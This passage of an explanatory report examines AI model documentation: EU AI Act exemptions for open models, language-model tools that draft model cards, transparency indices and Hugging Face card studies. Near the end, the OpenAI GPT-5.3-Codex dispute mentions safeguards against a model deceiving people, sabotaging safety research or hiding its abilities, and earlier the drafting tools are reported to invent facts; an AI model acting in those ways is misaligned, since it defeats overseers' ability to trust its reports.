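A small team that releases its model openly can avoid much of this work. It does not have to write technical documentation for authorities or information for downstream providers, and if it is outside the EU, it does not need a representative there. The European Commission says that to qualify, the team must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must not charge for it. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

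The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The team may require credit, require others to share modified versions on the same terms, or include narrow restrictions to protect public safety. Many models that people loosely call open would not meet these conditions.

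Even the developer of a fully open-source model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it or whether the developer respected copyright.

The exemption moves some of the work to other small firms. A start-up that builds on an exempt model has no right to the information that the provider of a closed model would owe it, so it has to rely on the model card. A start-up whose product is high-risk also seems to need a written agreement with the model's developer, which a volunteer project may have little interest in signing. The omnibus exempts people who release tools and components under an open-source licence from such agreements, but not those who release general-purpose models.

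### What reliefs small firms get

Most of the relief in the omnibus applies to high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps, will be able to provide their technical file on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and the bodies that certify high-risk products must accept. Small and medium-sized firms can also meet some quality-management requirements more simply, an option the Act had previously reserved for the smallest businesses.

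The omnibus does not shorten the documents for general-purpose models, and the Model Documentation Form has the same fields for every provider. A small team that trains a closed model therefore has to gather the same facts as Google. But it can list fewer scraped domains in its public summary, and the Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their safety reports.

The rules on fines differ in the same way. For a breach of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine for a small firm or small mid-cap is a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. For a breach involving a general-purpose model, it is 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 million, the maximum fine is therefore EUR 600,000 for most breaches involving a high-risk system, but EUR 15 million for a breach involving a model. The Commission has to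 keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose anything close to EUR 15 million on a company of that size.

Another change could help firms report how well their models work for different groups of people. To measure this, a firm may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. The European Parliament and Council now allow developers of any AI system or model to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. The firm must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, delete them afterwards and record why it needed them, so a small team may still decide that the test is not worth the effort.

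### How small teams write a card

A developer that fine-tunes a model rarely writes its card from scratch. Hugging Face can fill in some of the technical entries, and the developer can take much of the rest from the base model's card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) note in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that the cards of fine-tuned and compressed models often extend the original card. One of their examples is a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2, whose card combines the original text with details of the compression.

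Copying from the base model's card saves time but can mislead readers. If a developer copies a table of safety scores without saying which version of the model was tested, readers will assume the scores still hold after fine-tuning. It is safer to link to the base model's card, name the exact version, and describe only what changed. The EU asks the same of firms whose modifications are large enough to make them providers.

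The new part of the card can be short. It should state which data the developer added, what the fine-tuning was for, how the new version performed in tests and which uses the developer advises against. A firm that logs its fine-tuning data, as the customer-service firm does, already has the information about added data and only needs to decide how much of it to publish.

### Language models that draft cards

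Developers can also ask a language model to write the first draft of a model card. Toma and colleagues built two tools for this. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, plus two more on how to use the model and the hardware it needs. MCGenie writes a new card from the model's research paper, configuration files and other material.

To test them, the researchers began with the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models on Hugging Face. They kept only cards in English with at least 1,000 words of description, removed fine-tuned and compressed models, and took one card from each organisation. They then removed unsuitable entries by hand, which left 48 cards.

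The researchers checked MCTidy's output against lists of every fact in the original cards, typically 69 per card. The tool lost a median of 4.5% of the facts, or about three per typical card, and put content in the wrong place in 1.9% of the sections. It occasionally invented information, mostly in a few descriptive sections that a person could check quickly.

Of MCGenie's 48 cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had an error in one section. Some errors were speculation, and others were statements that the cited source did not support. The generated text differed most from the original in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Of the tool's inputs, the research paper helped most, while configuration files made little difference.

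These results probably overstate how well MCGenie would work for a small firm. The sample consists of popular base models with long cards, and a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own customers seldom publishes a research paper about it. The tool's language model may also have been trained on some of the original cards.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that omissions were a bigger problem than errors. It matched research papers with the corresponding code repositories and Hugging Face pages to create 2,541 sets of documents about models or datasets. Language models combined all three sources into a reference card for each set. Two experts rated a sample of 100 of these cards, with average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone, and three others graded a sample of the results.

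| Model that wrote the cards | Average quality of model cards, out of 5 | Share of the reference model cards' fields that it filled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini's draft left out most of the model card, but what it included was well written, so a developer who only read it through might be satisfied and miss the gaps. Comparing the draft with the template field by field would reveal them.

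All ten models did worse on dataset cards than on model cards. The best, Qwen3-30B, filled only 70% of the dataset fields, because papers tend to include little about privacy, security or maintenance. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but less than half of those on ethical considerations. Giving Qwen3-30B the code repository and Hugging Face page as well barely improved its cards, so Zhang and colleagues think it was failing to extract details scattered through long documents.

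Qwen3-30B's lead may partly reflect how the test was set up. The researchers used the same model to pick out the evidence for the reference cards, so it would tend to find the same facts again. One of the three graders was also a Qwen model.

Drafting a card this way costs almost nothing. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B could process a million input tokens and generate 200,000 for about $0.15, enough for dozens of cards. The main expense is the time of someone who knows the model well enough to check the draft. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to treat generated cards as preliminary drafts that a person must review.

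Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes and miss less than the ones in these studies. But no language model can report the results of a test that nobody ran, or establish that customers consented to the use of their data if the firm kept no record. A model should leave those fields blank rather than fill them with a plausible guess.

### Do the templates burden small firms most?

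The templates may burden smaller developers more because documenting a model takes about the same amount of work whatever the developer's size. If it takes 20 working days to do properly, that is almost 2% of the year's work for a team of five, but less than 0.01% for a company with 1,000 staff. The larger company probably also has lawyers who have filled in similar forms before.

The 20-day figure is invented, and there is little evidence on how much time or money documentation really takes. Toma and colleagues say that writing a card is time-consuming and mentally demanding, and Zhang and colleagues say that developers outside the large laboratories often lack the capacity to keep careful documentation. Both papers take these points from earlier research to explain why automatic tools would be useful. The claims are reasonable, but a firm cannot use them to work out how many days or euros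 to set aside.

Judging by the forms, gathering the information probably takes more work than writing it up. In the Model Documentation Form, the suggested lengths for the fields on design, use and training add up to about 1,500 words, which an engineer who has the facts could write in a day or two. Finding out where a two-year-old dataset came from could take much longer, and may be impossible if the person who downloaded it has left.

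Small teams have shown that they can document their training data. Small projects were the first to publish summaries of it, and they have earned most of the best grades since. These projects are not typical of small developers, though, because many of them want to be known for openness and have simpler data to describe.

Templates plausibly save work for a firm with many business customers, because it can answer their common questions once. The European Commission says that signing the Code reduces a provider's administrative burden compared with proving compliance in other ways. Small companies such as Pleias, LINAGORA and Open Hippo have signed, presumably because they saw some advantage, but this does not show how much time they saved.

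Whether documentation wins customers is harder to judge. Even if fuller model cards attract more downloads, those downloads may not lead to sales. The written agreements for high-risk systems may matter more, since a supplier that cannot describe its data or tests could lose a contract to one that can.

The fixed-cost argument is strongest for a small company that trains a closed model, because it has to fill in the whole form. It is weakest for the far larger number of firms that fine-tune a model or use an API, since the EU requires model documentation from almost none of them. For makers of high-risk products, the argument's strength will depend largely on how short the Commission's simplified form is. In all these cases, documentation takes less work when developers record the facts as they go than when they have to reconstruct them after a customer or regulator asks.

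## How complete published documentation is

Researchers have measured how much developers publish, mostly by scoring a few companies in detail or by using software to search many model cards. Their results can look contradictory. In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 in one study and about 80% in another. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

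The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. It has 100 items, called indicators, and a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT gives a company one point for each item it discloses adequately. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover its use after release.

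For that edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own disclosures. For the other six, the researchers and an AI agent searched for published information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

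| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
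| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the set of companies changed. Four companies received scores for the first time in 2025, and they averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only 6 points, from 55 to 49.

Even for those nine companies, the test changed between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for after pre-training. Mistral's flagship model also changed from open-weight to closed, which explains part of the company's drop from 55 to 18.

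Some companies have stopped publishing details they once disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, which it had previously reported as 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

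### What companies disclose when someone asks

In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed how much compute they had used. Other disclosures were easy to make, such as confirming that they had not used human labour to create training data.

The following year, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

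The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The gap may exist because companies that are more open are also more willing to write reports. But for 59% of the indicators on what went into a model, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. A low score for Alibaba or xAI may therefore be partly due to the company not writing its own report.

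Companies earned 27% of the available points for disclosing what went into their models, compared with 46% for information about the models themselves and 49% for information about their use after release. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five basic properties of their training data, which include its size and mix of languages. Twelve published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests. Only four published risk evaluations when they released their models. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

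Google argued that exact figures for compute and parameters could help competitors and attackers piece together its methods. IBM and Writer disclosed both their compute and their development costs. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Detailed disclosure is therefore possible, but Google could lose more by it because its methods may be worth more to a competitor. IBM and Writer also sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask about training data.

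Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee good documentation. Among developers that published weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80 points, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The index gives every indicator the same weight, so a company earns as many points for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing its training compute. A company can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, if it says so and names the company that does. The researchers judge whether a disclosure answers the question, but they do not verify that the answer is accurate.

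The 2025 edition of the index came out on December 9, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The scores therefore predate the EU's enforcement powers and most of the public summaries of training content. Wan and colleagues expected those summaries to raise scores, and aligned their indicators with the EU template. The effect may be limited, because the index covers disclosure of a company's five largest sources of licensed data, which providers can keep secret under the template.

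Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent but narrower. It covers how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release, and describes progress as "uneven". Partnership on AI also warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour non-public disclosure. If so, scores on an index of public documentation could fall even while companies write more documentation overall.

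### Model cards on Hugging Face

The index covers 13 companies, while Hugging Face hosts almost three million public models. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) found cards for only 44.2% of the models in its sample. The cards' sections on limitations and evaluation were often empty.

By contrast, when Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, they found model cards for 498 (99.6%).

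The two studies sampled different models, so their figures do not show that documentation improved from 44% to nearly 100%. Liang and colleagues included obscure models, many of which were probably experiments their makers never expected others to use. They also found that most heavily downloaded models already had cards. Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models, so their figure better reflects the documentation that comes with a typical download, though it is a poor guide to what a typical developer writes.

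Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads then tended to rise. The association was moderate and the sample was small. The rise in downloads also does not show that anyone read the cards, since software can download a model automatically and a fuller card may just make a model easier to find.

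Chae and colleagues found much less in the cards than the near-universal figure suggests.

| What they looked for | Models, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The reported share of models with a use policy depends on where the researchers looked for one. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would almost double the share with a policy, to about 40%. Leaving them out is reasonable, since someone who reads only the card would not learn of the policy.

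The researchers measured the depth of safety documentation by counting keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Some keywords are broad enough to match unrelated text. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which helps explain why 256 cards appear to cover that subject. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content, so a card that mentions synthetic training data would count. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, even in instructions for setting up a programming environment.

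Keyword counts can also be too low because they miss safety tests that are described in other words or in a separate report that the card links to. A card that says "we did not test for bias" could get the same credit as one with a table of results. The 75.2% for safety-specific fields seems to be based on the same keywords, so it is probably closer to the share of cards that mention safety than to the share that explain how developers tested for it.

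A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords its card contained (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while cards for Qwen models tended to contain few. The result for downloads applies only within the top 500 models, all of which are popular, so it is compatible with the finding that popular models are more likely than obscure ones to have a card at all.

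### A larger count, with a less reliable tool

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a program that turns each model's page into a bill of materials and gives that bill a completeness score out of 100.

The average score was 54, but a model with the lowest result in every category would still score about 47. Every list got the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format's version number, which the program can supply for any model. Models earned an average of about 6 of the 30 points based on the model card.

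Licences appeared in 73.1% of the lists, training datasets in 39.4%, technical limitations in 16.7% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.8%. Limitations were listed for 49.0% of models with both a named dataset and a link to a research paper, compared with 7.2% of models with neither. Developers who write papers have probably already gathered the facts that a card needs.

The lowest figures are doubtful. Intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics appeared in none of the 97,940 lists, but many Hugging Face cards have sections on these topics. The program probably missed this information or put it in the wrong place. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's limitations may have affected the results.

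The description field was filled in 99.99% of the lists, but only 211 lists (0.22%) had a meaningful description rather than a placeholder. A count of filled fields can therefore be close to 100% even when the fields contain almost nothing. These figures do not mean that almost no developer described a model.

### The undisclosed models behind a model

A model card can have every usual section and still not mention another model that was used to train the one it describes. A developer might train a new model on answers from an older one, or have the older one judge the new model's answers during training. The new model may pick up the older one's biases, its way of refusing requests or its blind spots. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem".

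The usual entry for a base model does not reveal these influences, because the developer has not copied any parameters. In the earlier example, the customer-service firm's card would name the open-weight model the firm fine-tuned, but might not name the separate model that wrote 64% of the training examples.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that has a heritage section. In it, the developer names each upstream model and its provider, and ticks whether that model influenced the new one by generating training data, serving as a model to imitate, or judging answers. The developer also states whether the influence affected abilities, style, refusals or safety rules, and estimates the share of training data that came from upstream models.

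The next part of the card covers alignment training. For each stage, the developer records whether the feedback came from people or AI. If another model gave the feedback, the developer also records its name and how much of its work people checked.

The developer reports how the model responded to harmful requests, including reworded requests, role-play and pressure over several turns. An example in the template reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date and who or what judged the answers, but not the judge's error rate. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important.

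The heritage section would help the firm's customers most if developers filled it in honestly, but a developer that trained on a rival's output in breach of the rival's terms has a reason not to, because it would be admitting the breach in public. The template lets developers mark the use of synthetic data as "Unknown" and its source as "Unspecified". Other entries are tick-boxes, such as one for resistance to role-play attacks, with no threshold for what counts as resistance. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively, and they suggest outside audits. They leave it to future research to measure whether their approach reduces misuse.

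### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), the study that put xAI at about 80%, used language models as scorers. For each item on the study's list, a program searched the web for the developer's documentation. Three language models then labelled what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the study used the majority label. Evaluating 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total.

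The items have different weights.

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as jailbreaks, deception and hallucinations | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. Under these weights, a developer could disclose nothing about its training data, hardware, software or energy use and still score 80%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 20 indicators on data and nine on compute, so the same developer would lose at least 29 points there.

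The two studies also considered different documents. Wan and colleagues judged Grok 3 and gave it no points for risks or for mitigations in the model itself. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published in November 2025 and which mostly covers refusals, adversarial attacks and dangerous uses. xAI may therefore have become more open about safety tests between the two models, while still disclosing little about how it builds them. Microsoft's result needs the same care, since the AI Accountability Lab gave the company's EU summary for Phi-4 only a D for transparency.

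The biggest gaps were in tests for deception, hallucinations and child safety, where the 50 models together lost 148, 124 and 116 points out of a possible 200 for each item (4 per model). Not every lost point is a fault, because the sample includes vision models, and a deception test would make little sense for a model that only sorts images.

The low cost makes it practical to repeat the scoring whenever a developer updates its documents. But Mamirov and colleagues do not report how often the language models agreed with human reviewers, and developers had no chance to correct mistakes. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for disclosures, it found information that people had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove.

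Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's internal workings.

The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about use. A person can recognise most of these, but software that looks for one fixed heading will miss sections with other names. This may be one reason Erfan and colleagues' program found so little.

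### What a filled field proves

Estimates of the share of Hugging Face model cards that deal with safety range from 10% to 75%. Erfan and colleagues counted entries that a program could extract, Mamirov and colleagues counted cards that covered the topic, and Chae and colleagues apparently counted keywords. The samples differ too, but even the same card could count as dealing with safety under one definition and not under another. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many developers tested their models properly.

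None of these studies systematically checked whether the documents were true. Three language models could all rate a paragraph about jailbreak tests as detailed even if nobody ran the tests. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what independent users got, so readers cannot assume that a complete card is accurate.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to measuring accuracy with its indicators for repeatable tests. A company that publishes its code and prompts gives outsiders a way to catch a false score, but the index does not record whether anyone has tried to do so.

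Usefulness is harder to score because it depends on what the reader has to decide. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, checks documentation against a list based on the EU Code of Practice, because a public body that chooses a poorly documented model has to take on the work of assessing its risks. That list is closer to such a reader's needs than a general count of sections, but an agency would still have to judge whether the tests resembled its own work.

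Developers who know the scoring criteria can also tailor their answers to them. Almost all of IBM's answers in the 2025 index follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. This makes them easy to compare with other companies' answers, but a company could earn the same points by using that format with wrong figures.

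## Whether documentation requirements improve outside scrutiny

Most studies of AI documentation measure how much developers write. Legislators want more from a documentation duty: people outside the company should be able to examine models better than before. For that, four things have to happen:

1. The duty leads developers to produce documents that they would not have produced anyway.
2. Outsiders find the documents and understand them.
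3. Outsiders can check whether the documents are true.
4. Someone who can influence the developer acts on what they find.

A law can succeed on the first items in this list and fail on the later ones, since complete documents are little help if nobody can tell whether they are accurate. There is also less evidence on the later items. Researchers have counted documents many times, but the evidence on checking them and acting on them comes from a handful of cases, most of which involve OpenAI.

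### Do duties produce documents?

Researchers knew of four EU training-data summaries in January 2026, 39 in early August and 80 in early December. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, but these may explain only part of the increase. Developers also released more models in those months, and new models needed summaries. The AI Accountability Lab may also have got better at searching. It found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only after a lot of manual work, so some summaries may have been online for a while before it counted them. Developers also faced questions from journalists and criticism from the Lab's researchers, who presented their assessment of the first summaries at a leading conference in June.

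OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released major models in the second half of 2025, before anyone could fine them, and did not complete the template, so new releases can't be the main reason. Open Future looked for their disclosures at the time, so better searching can't explain the difference either. Criticism probably helped, but researchers had complained about secrecy over training data for years without getting anything like these documents.

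The summaries almost certainly exist because of the law, since they follow an official template that developers had little other reason to complete. The approach of enforcement probably explains why the largest developers finally published theirs, but nobody knows how many of the 80 would have appeared without it. Checking web archives for when each summary first appeared would help answer this. A cluster around August 2 would suggest that enforcement prompted publication, while a steady flow after each release would suggest that the legal duty alone was enough.

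By comparison, some companies have made voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024.

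The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The companies did particularly badly on the three indicators for protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17% (eight of the 48 available points), and 11 companies earned no points on them.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it. OpenAI might have done the same things without making the commitments, so its high score does not prove that they worked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and what they changed.

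The White House commitments also let companies avoid reporting on some models. The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Under either version, a company could release any number of slightly weaker models without having to publish a report.

A company can delay a document it has only promised, as Google did with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available free on March 25, 2025, with no information about safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the model an "experimental" release. Fortune reported that critics saw the missing card as a breach of both the White House commitments and the promises Google made in Seoul.

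Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester.

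Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. So five months after the launch, the lawmakers got one fact that Google had previously withheld. They needed no technical skill or special access to see that a document was missing. But they could not impose a penalty, and Google could argue about what counted as a release. A law with a deadline and a fine gives a company less room for that argument.

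Even a legal duty can produce documents that contain few of the facts legislators wanted. A 2010 US law requires companies to report whether certain minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or neighbouring countries, where mining has financed armed groups. The US Government Accountability Office (2015), in *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule*, examined a sample of the first reports. It found that 99% of the companies had asked where their minerals came from, but 67% could not determine whether they came from the region, and none could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

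Some of those companies struggled to get the information from their suppliers. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, or trains on another model's output, is in a similar position. Requiring it to fill in more fields will not help if only the original developer knows the answers. The duty has to apply to the company that has the information, so the EU weakens its rules by exempting open-source developers from giving information to downstream providers.

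### Do outsiders find and understand the documents?

Critics of disclosure laws often predict that companies will treat them as a box-ticking exercise. The AI Accountability Lab believes this has already happened with the EU summaries, and accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". Many summaries named one model without mentioning variants that they presumably also covered. Some providers used theirs for marketing. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, which a rightsholder would probably look for first.

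The Lab can show that answers are vague, but not why. A company might be evading the law, or it might have cautious lawyers and an unclear template. Box-ticking also does less harm when questions are closed. If the template asks whether a company trained on its users' conversations, a tick is informative because it commits the company to an answer that could be false. In a free-text field, the company can write that it "may use" a filter, which commits it to nothing. Regulators could therefore limit the harm by asking more closed questions about matters that companies would rather not discuss.

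Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first settle who will read a document and which decisions it should inform. They borrow the idea of material information from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the reader's decision. Benchmark scores, for example, might be material to a customer choosing a model but would mean little to most investors. Both have worked on sustainability reporting for decades. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

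This test is useful, but the EU summaries suggest that naming an audience is not enough. The European Commission put rightsholders first, yet in August no provider the Lab assessed had listed the domains it crawled, which a newspaper would most need to know when deciding whether to complain. People for whom the documents were not written also use them. For example, a bereaved family's lawyers made more public use of one table in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card than most researchers did.

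Allison-Hope and Wallace also want documents to be comparable, with the same topics, formats and methods for every company. Comparability is one of the best arguments for legal duties, since companies left alone tend to choose their own measures. Drinking water rules in the United States provide some evidence for this argument. Since the late 1990s, water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of the legal limits. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that the policy reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%, among the larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers.

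The water reports had two advantages over AI documents. The law set the limits, so a violation meant the same thing for every supplier, and customers received the reports by post. AI developers could already report some facts in a standard form, such as a model's release date, its licence or the names of its crawlers. Rates of harmful answers would not be comparable, even if they looked comparable, unless the law also specified how to measure them.

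The best recent example of outsiders learning from a model card is the card for a single-task classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026, which estimates whether a new image shows child sexual abuse. Technology companies, charities and investigators use such software to block uploads and decide which reports to examine first. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe the card as the first of its kind in a field where a few companies sell classifiers and publish almost nothing about them. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original paper on model cards, is one of the five authors, so the group was likely to welcome the document.

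OpenAI broke down its results by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories are a crude way to describe how people look.

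With these figures, an organisation that uses the classifier can lower the score at which it flags an image or have people review more doubtful cases. Researchers know which gap to investigate, and OpenAI will find it hard to avoid questions about whether the next version has narrowed it. Nobody can say whether a rival classifier would do better, because other developers do not publish model cards for theirs.

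That silence is the main argument for making the breakdown compulsory. Rodriguez and colleagues say that companies hold back partly because they fear criticism or even liability. OpenAI published a figure that reflects badly on its product, while its competitors, which may have worse figures, published nothing and escaped comparison. According to an earlier article in Tech Policy Press, the market did not solve this because child-safety software comes from very few suppliers, who felt no pressure to provide reliable information. Developers of general-purpose software, by contrast, compete with hundreds of others for users who want such information, so those that offered it gained trust.

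But OpenAI published the card voluntarily, so this case is evidence of what a good card can do, not of what a documentation requirement would achieve. A classifier is also much easier to document than a general-purpose model, because it has one task and everyone agrees which mistake matters most. A large language model may serve different groups of people badly in a hospital, a bank and a school, and no single table could cover all three.

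### Can outsiders check them?

The easiest check is to compare a company's documents with one another. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. Within about a week, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking those rules and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both the accusation and OpenAI's response.

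The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. The company replied that it needed them only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

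Because both documents were public, outsiders could argue about the wording as well as OpenAI could, but they could not settle the factual question of whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model did not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

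With the two documents, outsiders could make a precise legal accusation without any access to the company. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, observed that SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. A less specific plan is harder to break, so other companies may have learned from this case to write vaguer frameworks.

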